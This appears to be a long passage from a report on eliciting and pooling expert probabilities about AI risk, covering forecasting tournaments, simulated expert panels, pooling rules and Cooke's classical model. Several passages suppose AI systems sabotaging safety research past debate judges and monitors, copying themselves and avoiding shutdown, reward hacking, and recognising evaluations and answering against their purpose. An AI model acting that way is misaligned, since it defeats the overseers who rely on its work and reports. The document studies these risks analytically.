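*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a language model's help. The experts considered five hacking puzzles in order of difficulty, each time assuming that the puzzle was the hardest one the model could solve. The organisers told them that the chance without a model was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters. The experts estimated the chance at 30–35% with models of that time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

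The organisers invited twenty people, of whom eleven accepted and seven answered every question. After the workshop, the organisers learned in conversation that two had misread the question, and excluded their answers. The other experts had also made different assumptions, for example about whether the model could solve a puzzle every time or only once. Some felt that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had pushed them to raise their estimate each time.

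The experts worked in two groups. Here are their estimates for the fourth puzzle:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

After discussion, members of each group agreed more with one another, but the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. Group A concluded that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware involves many messy, connected problems, so solving isolated puzzles means little. If the organisers had run only one group, they would have found the experts nearly unanimous and reported either 58% or 33%. With so few people, this could be chance, but splitting a panel in two takes almost no extra effort and can expose this kind of false consensus.

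The larger study, from December 2025, covered a whole ransomware attack, including the number of attackers and the size of the ransom. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine took part. The attack had ten parts, each with five levels of AI ability, which made 50 four-step questions per round, although the organisers skipped steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success. The experts answered in their own time and discussed their estimates in an online workshop led by superforecasters.

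The study also tested whether experts recognized when their estimates were unusual. Someone who has the same information as everyone else but gives an unusual answer should probably give a wider range too. For each expert, the researchers calculated the correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the group's average. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts adjusted for disagreement and others hardly did. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline on the page and may have overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they hope that publishing them will let other experts say which ones are wrong.

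### When concerned and sceptical forecasters work together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to design a test of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, as a follow-up to its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that half of the 22 participants were concerned about AI risk and half, mainly superforecasters, were sceptical. The two groups spent eight weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments, and forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

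| Median forecast | At the start | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The concerned group lowered its forecast by 5 percentage points, but that forecast was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that neither side had moved much towards the other. It found little sign that the participants had failed to engage or had misunderstood each other.

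The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Each participant estimated how likely this finding was and how high they would consider the long-term risk in either case. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 point. The question also wasn't entirely clear. A reader of the institute's summary asked whether the AI would have to restart copies of itself when someone switched one off, or break into secure computing clusters, which is much harder.

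The two sides' forecasts were far closer over a longer period. When asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this as one of the project's most thought-provoking results. The closer forecasts suggest that much of the groups' disagreement is about how fast things will happen and how well people will adapt, though they don't show agreement about extinction, because the question covered more outcomes as well as a longer period. The institute found that differences in long-term expectations explained more of the disagreement than differences about the years to 2030.

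The institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so they may have been harder to persuade than most researchers. Their forecasts also predate the recent progress in AI. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the journal version, presents the project as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration. Organisers who bring together supporters and critics of an alignment approach should probably expect a clearer account of their disagreement, not a compromise figure.

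### Panels of language models

Experts are scarce and expensive, so several teams have tried replacing them with language models. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) built a panel of 50 simulated experts from one small model, GPT-4o-mini, and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel made estimates for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its answers fell below 10 points. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were settled after the model's training data ended, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. But its probabilities were less extreme, and good calibration alone doesn't show that it was more accurate.

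Barrett and colleagues argue that a panel of simulated experts is easier to reproduce than a human one, which would help outsiders check a developer's figures. But the panel could make the same error every time it is run. Its formula also gives more weight to simulated experts whose answers change little between rounds, whether or not their stubbornness is justified.

To test panels against known answers, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked panels of five to estimate it from the other agents' scores. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates were off by about 5 percentage points on average. The panels' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The estimates became much worse when the researchers withheld the names of the agents and the benchmark, so the panels were using knowledge about the agents.

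Comparisons of simulated experts with human experts gave mixed results. On the questions from SaferAI's pilot, GPT-5.1's panel was within 5 points of Group A on average, while the two human groups were about 17 points apart. In SaferAI's larger study, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

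Giving one model several roles adds little variety. In Lorenz and Fritz's replication of the larger study, different roles played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 points after the summary of the group's views. The same role played by different models still differed by 4.4 points. Five simulated experts that run on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and their agreement is very weak evidence.

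The simulated panels were most useful for finding bad questions. Both models gave strangely low answers about the size of ransoms. Their written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied two figures from the briefing, a 30% chance that a victim pays and a $550,000 average payment, although the question was about the payment when a victim does pay. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. An organiser could test a draft questionnaire on a few models in an afternoon and fix such problems before any expert sees it.

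Simulated panels have a further problem when the question is whether people can control AI, because the panel consists of the kind of system it is assessing. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models may recognise that they are part of an evaluation and give answers that don't serve its purpose. Human experts have interests too, but they don't all share the same training. Policymakers may also refuse to rely on a simulated panel, however well it scores.

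### A protocol for one alignment approach

Suppose a company has announced that debate is its main check on safety research done by AI, and a regulator wants to know whether it will pass the outside audit described earlier, which requires a report before 2032 that lists no sabotage approved by the judges. The regulator could proceed like this:

1. *Test the question.* Two people outside the project, and a few language models, restate it in their own words. The organisers rewrite anything they misread.
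2. *Separate the roles.* Two researchers who work on debate and two critics write the briefing, with the evidence for and against. They answer questions but don't give estimates.
3. *Choose the panel.* Eight evaluators take part, such as oversight researchers who don't work on debate, security auditors and forecasters with good records. They form two groups of four.
4. *Ask privately for an overall probability.* Nobody sees anyone else's number, and the briefing contains none.
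5. *Ask for the steps.* Each evaluator gives a probability for every step, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. For measurable quantities, such as the share of planted sabotage the judges will catch, the organisers use the four-step question.
6. *Discuss.* Each group sees its members' answers without names and talks through the largest differences with a facilitator. The groups don't meet.
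7. *Ask again privately.* Evaluators also say what evidence would change their answer most.

Here is how the fifth step might go for one evaluator, who has given an overall figure of 50%:

| Step | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| The auditors publish their report in time | 70% |
| The AI attempts sabotage at least once | 80% |
| The judges approve at least one attempt, if there are any | 80% |
| The auditors find an approved attempt, if there is one | 80% |

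The chance that the AI commits sabotage, the judges approve it and the auditors find it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%. The chance of passing is therefore 0.7 × 49% = 34%, well below the evaluator's original answer of 50%. The facilitator asks about the gap, and whether the evaluator took the earlier steps into account when estimating the auditors' chance of finding the sabotage. The evaluator realises that an AI clever enough to fool the judges would probably fool many auditors too, and lowers that estimate from 80% to 50%. This raises the chance of passing to 48%, close to the original answer.

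The correction does not make debate any safer. The chance that the auditors report on time and the judges really have approved no sabotage is still 0.7 × 36% = 25%. By the evaluator's own figures, nearly half the probability of passing the audit comes from cases where nobody found the sabotage. The regulator could not have learned this from the 50%, and should ask the panel for both probabilities. The facilitator should also ask whether finding sabotage might delay the report, because the calculation assumes it wouldn't.

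The organisers then publish both groups' answers from both rounds, with the reasons but without names. Someone outside the project keeps the names until 2032, when the regulator will be able to score the evaluators' forecasts against the audit result. If the two groups' final figures differ widely, the report should give both figures and the argument behind each before any average.

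## Combining judgments that disagree

Pooling combines several people's probabilities into one by a rule, so that a regulator with one decision to make can use the differing judgments of a panel. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the common rules usually give results within about 3 percentage points of each other. When experts disagree more widely, the choice of rule can make the result several times larger or smaller.

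### Three pooling rules

Suppose four experts put the chance that a monitor will miss a serious sabotage attempt in its first year at 1%, 10%, 50% and 80%. The *mean*, the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts, is about 35%. The *median* is the middle answer or, for an even number of experts, halfway between the two middle answers, which here is 30%.

The *geometric mean of odds* takes three steps. First turn each probability *p* into odds, *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*). Then multiply the odds of all *n* experts and take the *n*th root:

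*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The last step is to convert the resulting odds, *O*, back into a probability, *O* / (1 + *O*). The four experts' odds are 0.0101, 0.111, 1 and 4. Their product is 0.0045, its fourth root is 0.259, and the combined probability is 0.259 / 1.259 = 21%.

| Rule | Four experts | If the 1% were 0.01% | Two camps at 0.1% and 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 35% | 35% | 12.6% |
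| Median | 30% | 30% | 12.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 21% | 7.5% | 1.8% |

The last column uses the starting forecasts of the sceptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration on AI risk. The third column shows the effect of one extreme answer. When the lowest estimate drops from 1% to 0.01%, only the geometric mean of odds falls noticeably. That fall is appropriate if the expert who gave the estimate has inside knowledge of the monitor, but if the expert is just overconfident, the median is safer. A single answer of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean zero regardless of the other answers, and seven participants in the 2022 tournament on existential risk gave that answer for extinction from AI.

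The arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities is correct if exactly one expert is right and you have no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. If each expert is equally likely to be right, that person's probability should be 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%, which makes more sense if each expert has part of the evidence and neither is simply right.

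Supporters of the geometric mean also point out that it gives the same answer whether experts update on new evidence before or after their judgments are pooled. Suppose the monitor fails a test, and all four experts agree that failing is three times as likely if the monitor is going to miss an attempt as if it isn't. Each expert's odds of a miss then triple, and the geometric mean rises to 44% in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 49% if the experts update first and 62% if they pool first. This is a weaker objection to the arithmetic mean than it seems, because someone who thinks one of the experts is right should now give more weight to those who thought the monitor more likely to fail the test. With those weights, both orders give 62%.

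The geometric mean has its own inconsistency. Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance of a first failure in 2027 and 9% in 2028, and another gives 40% and 10%. Pooling each year separately gives 7.6% and 9.5%, or 17% in total, but pooling the experts' totals of 10% and 50% gives 25%. Anyone who bets on all of these figures is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Pooling the three outcomes (2027, 2028 or neither) together removes the contradiction but gives a total of 19%, so the answer still depends on how the organisers divide up the possibilities. The arithmetic mean gives a total of 30% by all three methods.

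The geometric mean has done slightly better than the mean and the median on questions with known answers. It beat both when Ville Satopää and colleagues compared the rules on 69 geopolitical questions that 1,300 forecasters had answered. On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the Brier scores were 0.138 for the mean, 0.134 for the median and 0.130 for the geometric mean. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved all three to between 0.116 and 0.122, so the weighting made more difference than the choice of rule. These results come from large crowds forecasting questions that were soon resolved, and they may not hold for a small panel that disagrees about superintelligence.

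### Extremizing and shared evidence

None of the three rules can give a figure outside the range of the experts' answers, even though the right figure is sometimes outside it. Suppose four experts all start at 50%, and each then finds a different piece of evidence that raises them to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone with all four pieces would multiply the odds to get (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1, or 97%, but all three rules would give only 70%.

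Extremizing corrects for this by raising the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1, which pushes the pooled probability away from 50%. In this example, *a* = 4 gives the correct 97%. For the panel that pooled to 21%, *a* = 1.5 would give 12%.

If the four experts had all read the same paper, 70% would already be right and extremizing would count the paper four times. Most panels are somewhere in between. A standard formula shows how quickly overlap reduces the value of a panel. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, then averaging *n* experts is worth as much as averaging

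*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 and a thousand are worth 2. AI safety researchers read many of the same papers and talk to each other a lot, so their agreement gives little reason to extremize.

Satopää and colleagues got their best results with values of *a* between about 1.2 and 3.9. On the Metaculus questions, a value of 2.5 changed the Brier score by only about 0.001 and worsened the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The site's forecasters were underconfident before 2020 and later improved, so a correction that suited the earlier forecasts would have been too strong for the later ones.

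Extremizing can push a probability the wrong way because it moves estimates away from 50%, which is often the wrong starting point. Suppose two experts share a base rate of 1% for some failure, and each has independent evidence that raises their estimate to 5%. Together, the two pieces of evidence should raise the probability to about 22%, but extremizing the pooled 5% with *a* = 2 lowers it to 0.3%. Researchers who don't agree on a base rate for AI catastrophe can't tell which way to move their pooled estimates of it, so they shouldn't extremize them.

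### Cooke's classical model

Organisers can test the experts and give more weight to those who do well. The best-known way to do this is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Analysts have used it to assess nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how it works.

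Experts answer the questions of interest and seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For each question, they give three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

The *calibration score* measures how well the seed questions bear this out. If *M* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the share of true values that fell in an interval and *p* is the share that should have, the analyst calculates

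*T* = 2*M* Σ *s* ln(*s* / *p*)

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance, so higher is better. The analyst calculates it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

The *information score* rewards experts for being specific. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that includes every expert's values and the truth, and extends it by 10% at each end. If *r* is the share of this range that an interval takes up, the score is Σ *p* ln(*p* / *r*), averaged over the questions. On a range of 0 to 100, an expert who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15, and one who gives 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55.

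Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight, and each remaining expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. To choose the cut-off, the analyst scores the pooled answers to the seed questions as if they came from another expert, and picks the cut-off that gives the highest score. The following example uses three invented experts, ten seed questions and a cut-off of 0.05.

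| Expert | True values in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 50% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 0.004 | 0 |

Six of the ten true values fell outside C's 90% ranges, even though C sounds the most precise. Equal weighting would still give C a third of the total weight. Calibration scores often differ by a factor of thousands within a panel, while information scores differ much less, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by being specific.

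### How well performance weights have worked

Experts differ enough in calibration for testing to be worthwhile. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) examined 49 studies with 516 experts, of whom only 133 had a calibration score above 0.05. The paper also shuffled the answers among the members of each panel to see how much the scores would vary by luck alone. In 20 of the 49 studies, the experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels, whereas luck would produce about two or three such studies.

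Showing that performance weights improve the pooled answer is harder. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies, but they tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them. They then set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, for every possible split. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies in this test. Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies, and performance weights won in 42.

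Performance weights won these comparisons because they gave narrower ranges. Their average calibration score on the held-out questions was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that Cooke's early comparisons judged the methods by the same product of scores that sets the weights, which may have favoured his method. The objection also applies to the later tests, but not to a comparison by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues, who checked which method's median was closer to the truth. Across 75 million held-out predictions, performance weights won 74% of the time.

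Other tests were less favourable. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time and found that performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in a set of 28 studies but not in a larger set of 40. Cooke argues that leaving out one question is unfair to his method. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives 20%, and half of the tosses land heads. The experts deserve equal weight, which makes their combined forecast 50%. If you leave out one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. The forecast is biased in the same way against whichever toss you leave out.

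The weights can also be unstable with so few seed questions. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts got some weight in at least one split of the questions, and seven of them went from no weight to all of it depending on which questions the analysts held out. Small differences in calibration scores mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical 90% ranges, one of whom got four of the ten medians exactly right. That expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83, because of how the formula assigns a true value that falls on the border between two intervals. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions, while Cooke originally suggested eight to ten.

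Even 15 may be too few if the questions are related. The calibration score treats seed questions as independent, but their answers often share a cause, such as an economic shock that affects several regions (Calleo, 2026, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*). One surprise can then make a well-calibrated expert miss many questions at once. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

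### Seed questions for alignment

The best seed questions are on the same subject as the questions of interest and get their answers shortly after the experts respond. Analysts often have to settle for answers that already exist but that the experts haven't seen, or for related subjects. If the question of interest is how much sabotage the judges of AI debates will catch in 2030, the seed questions might ask for these percentages:

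| | Answer arrives soon | Answer exists but is unpublished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same subject | Planted sabotage the judges will catch in next month's test (best) | Planted sabotage they caught in a developer's internal test (acceptable) |
| Related subject | Reward hacks that will recur after a fix on the next model (acceptable) | Reward hacks that recurred on the last model (last resort) |

Someone who doesn't work for the developers would have to collect the unpublished results and keep them from panel members who do. The questions should also cover several models and research teams. If all 15 questions concern one model and it turns out to be unusually good at deception, every expert who didn't expect this will get most of them wrong for the same reason, as Calleo warns.

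The classical model is made for quantities like these percentages. There is a version for yes-or-no events, but it needs many more seed questions and few analysts have used it. To combine estimates of the chance that an approach passes its audit, organisers would need a large set of yes-or-no questions and a different score, such as the Brier score.

Skill on the seed questions may not carry over to the questions that matter most. Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect someone who does well on one kind of task to do well on another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how those quantities depend on each other. They also say nobody knows yet how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring subjects. Weighting experts by their performance on seed questions about current models seems reasonable for an audit of next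 year's model. For claims about superintelligence, every seed question is on a related subject at best, so organisers should also publish the equal-weight result and show how much the weighting changed it.

### Who is on the panel

A combined estimate leaves out the opinions of people the organisers didn't ask, whichever formula they use. In May 2021, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) surveyed people who worked on long-term AI risk. About 117 received the survey and 44 replied. One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical AI safety research. MIRI's staff averaged 70%, while people who named another employer averaged about 19%. One respondent answered 1.9% and another 98%.

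The answers averaged 30%, but this depended heavily on how many MIRI staff replied. Five of the 27 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. A panel with that proportion would average 28%, one with no MIRI staff 19%, and one with half its members from MIRI 44%. Even insiders can misjudge the mix of opinions in their field. The organiser had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put a very similar risk above 10%, but only 11 of the 19 who replied did.

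In a February 2026 survey, taken before an invitation-only summit on existential security, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, and the mean was higher, at 34%, because nine people answered 70% or more. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in late 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for a similar outcome from AI within 100 years. The questions differ, and AI advanced a lot between the surveys, but the choice of panel probably affects the combined estimate more here than the choice between the mean and the median.

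People who think the risk is small were unlikely to be at the summit, and one critic guessed that those invited represented only about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. The survey is good evidence of what the invited group believes. Anyone who wants a broader estimate should choose which groups to include before seeing any answers, report each group separately, and show how the pooled figure changes with the proportion of each group.

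### Dempster's rule

Lohn proposes dividing an expert's judgment into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. These triplets have their own pooling method, Dempster's rule, which is meant for experts with independent evidence. In Lohn's example, two experts put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and 20% and admit no ignorance, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0].

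- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so the pooled probability of catastrophe is 0.03 / 0.71 = 4.2%. This is lower than either expert's estimate because the rule treats the two estimates as separate evidence against catastrophe. The geometric mean of the experts' odds, extremized with *a* = 2, gives exactly the same result. Yager's rule instead counts the conflict as ignorance, assigning 0.03 to catastrophe, 0.68 to no catastrophe and 0.29 to ignorance.

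The result depends on what an expert who says "15%" means by the other 85%. If both experts mean that they don't know, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80], and their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%, not 4.2%.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict between judgments, which can produce absurd results when they conflict strongly. Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist, imagined two doctors who examine the same patient. One gives meningitis 99% and a brain tumour 1%, while the other gives concussion 99% and a brain tumour 1%. Both doctors think a tumour is very unlikely, but the rule makes it certain because it is the only diagnosis they both allow.

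The usual defence of Dempster's rule is that the doctors can't both be fully reliable, and that the analyst should have allowed for this. If we assign 10% of each doctor's judgment to ignorance, the figure for a tumour falls from 100% to 1%. But then the analyst's guess about reliability largely determines the answer. For the two camps on AI risk, with no allowance for ignorance, the rule gives 0.03%, about a third of the sceptics' own estimate. Lohn acknowledges that these methods can give paradoxical results, and suggests a form of geometric pooling for experts who have read the same evidence. Most AI safety panels fit that description, so Dempster's rule is rarely the right choice for them.

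### Whether to pool at all

One could argue against pooling the two camps' estimates of AI risk. Neither pooled figure, 12.6% or 1.8%, matches what anyone in either camp believes. A reader who sees only the pooled figure might think that experts agree on a moderate risk, and wouldn't learn that the camps disagree about how fast AI will change the world. If either camp turned out to be right, the pooled figure would have been far off. It is more honest to report each camp's estimate, how many people support it, and their reasons.

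But a government deciding on a restriction has to choose one policy, so someone will weigh the camps of experts against each other, even if no one writes the weights down. Officials who do this informally can favour experts who support what they already wanted to do. That is harder if the organisers announce a rule for combining the answers before they collect any.

For camps like these, the mean is probably the better rule. They spent eight weeks reading each other's arguments and barely changed their minds, so they don't seem to hold separate evidence that would add up if combined. They have different worldviews, and at most one can be right. The geometric mean makes more sense within a camp, where people share a worldview and differ in the details.

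The government may not need the pooled figure. The restriction considered earlier, which would cost $10 billion and halve the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe, is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.2%. The sceptics' estimate of 0.1% is below that threshold, and the concerned group's 25% is far above it. With a weighted mean, the restriction is worthwhile if the concerned group gets more than 0.4% of the weight. With a weighted geometric mean of odds, the group needs about 12%. Officials can therefore ask whether there is at least a 1 in 250 chance that the concerned group is right, which is much easier to answer than whether the risk is 12.6% or 1.8%.

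## Checking calibration when outcomes are distant

Officials weighing two camps of experts would like to know which camp has been right in the past, but finding out takes more resolved claims than most people expect. Suppose a researcher makes 20 unrelated claims, each with 90% confidence, and 15 turn out to be true. A perfectly calibrated researcher would do this badly or worse only about 4% of the time, so this result is a reasonable ground for suspecting overconfidence. But a test that flags anyone with 15 or fewer correct claims would miss most people who are moderately overconfident.

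| How often the researcher's "90%" claims come true | Chance of 15 or fewer right out of 20 | Chance of 84 or fewer right out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 4% | 4% |
| 80% | 37% | 87% |
| 75% | 59% | 99% |

Safety claims are often much stronger than 90%. If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. A developer therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1% at the 95% level, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 470 trials instead of 300. The same arithmetic applies to checking whether a person who says "99% sure" is right at least 99% of the time.

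These figures assume that the claims are independent. If 100 claims concern the same few models, and the errors of any two claims have a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about nine independent claims under the formula for panels with shared evidence.

Small differences between forecasters are even harder to detect. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by 0.26 points per question over a season on Metaculus. The p-value was 0.935, so the result is no evidence that the professionals were better. The gap of about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 was statistically significant.

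Researchers can check calibration well when many questions resolve. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. They covered periods ranging from hours to years, while many claims about AI risk extend to 2100.

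### The 2022 tournament and its first results

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to try to build a forecasting record on catastrophic risks. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed the tournament to reward both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

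After four months of this, the groups still disagreed. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction from AI, the gap was about eightfold.

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

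| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more than specialists. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, though superforecasters were closer. For example, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Educated members of the public did far worse, and their typical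 score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

Individual participants still failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute points out that many questions favoured such rules because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Anyone who scores alignment researchers' forecasts should compare them with a simple rule like this, because a researcher who correctly predicts that 20 fixes won't generalise may only have noticed that most fixes don't.

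### Whether short-term accuracy tracks views of long-term risk

The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero. The organisers had hoped that the short-term questions would show whose long-term estimates to trust. If the most accurate quarter of the participants had put the risk from AI much higher than everyone else, for example, that would have been some reason to raise one's own estimate.

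This result is weaker than it sounds, because 38 questions measure a person's skill poorly, and a noisy measure makes real correlations look smaller. If the true correlation between skill and a risk estimate were 0.3, but only a fifth of the variation in accuracy scores reflected skill, the measured correlation would be about 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero with 169 people. The data do make a strong correlation unlikely.

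Taken alone, the AI questions favour the specialists, who did better on them and also think AI more dangerous, but probably only by about 2 or 4 to 1. The specialists gave the four outcomes probabilities 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be right only if the outcomes were independent. Language models improved faster than expected at everything at once, so the four outcomes were probably closer to one surprise than four. The evidence also concerns only how fast AI would progress, and a person can be right about that but wrong about whether anyone will be able to control the result.

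Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, makes a similar point about individual forecasters with good records. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. By Nardo's count, its technical predictions proved accurate, but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones didn't. Whether an alignment approach protects anyone depends partly on what companies and governments do, so even an excellent record on technical predictions supports only part of a claim that the approach will protect people.

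### LEAP's design and record

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI experts, addresses several weaknesses of earlier surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The experts answer new questions every month, and superforecasters and members of the public answer the same ones. Because the same people keep answering, the organisers can see who changes their mind and who was right.

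Respondents see background data and the rule for settling each question before they answer. If a question will resolve soon enough, their reward depends on their score. Some questions resolve within months and others in 2040 or later, so the organisers can eventually test whether people who are accurate in the short term tend to hold particular long-term views. The organisers also weight the answers so that the sample matches the people they invited. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of invitees, but correcting for this barely changed the results.

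Writing questions is hard even for specialists. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school lessons because so many people had misread it, and they later had to correct their report of a question about votes. An event can also narrowly fail to meet a question's criteria. In spring 2026 the median panellist gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the suspension didn't count because the models had already been released.

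Early results point the same way as the tournament's.

| Question | Median expert's forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
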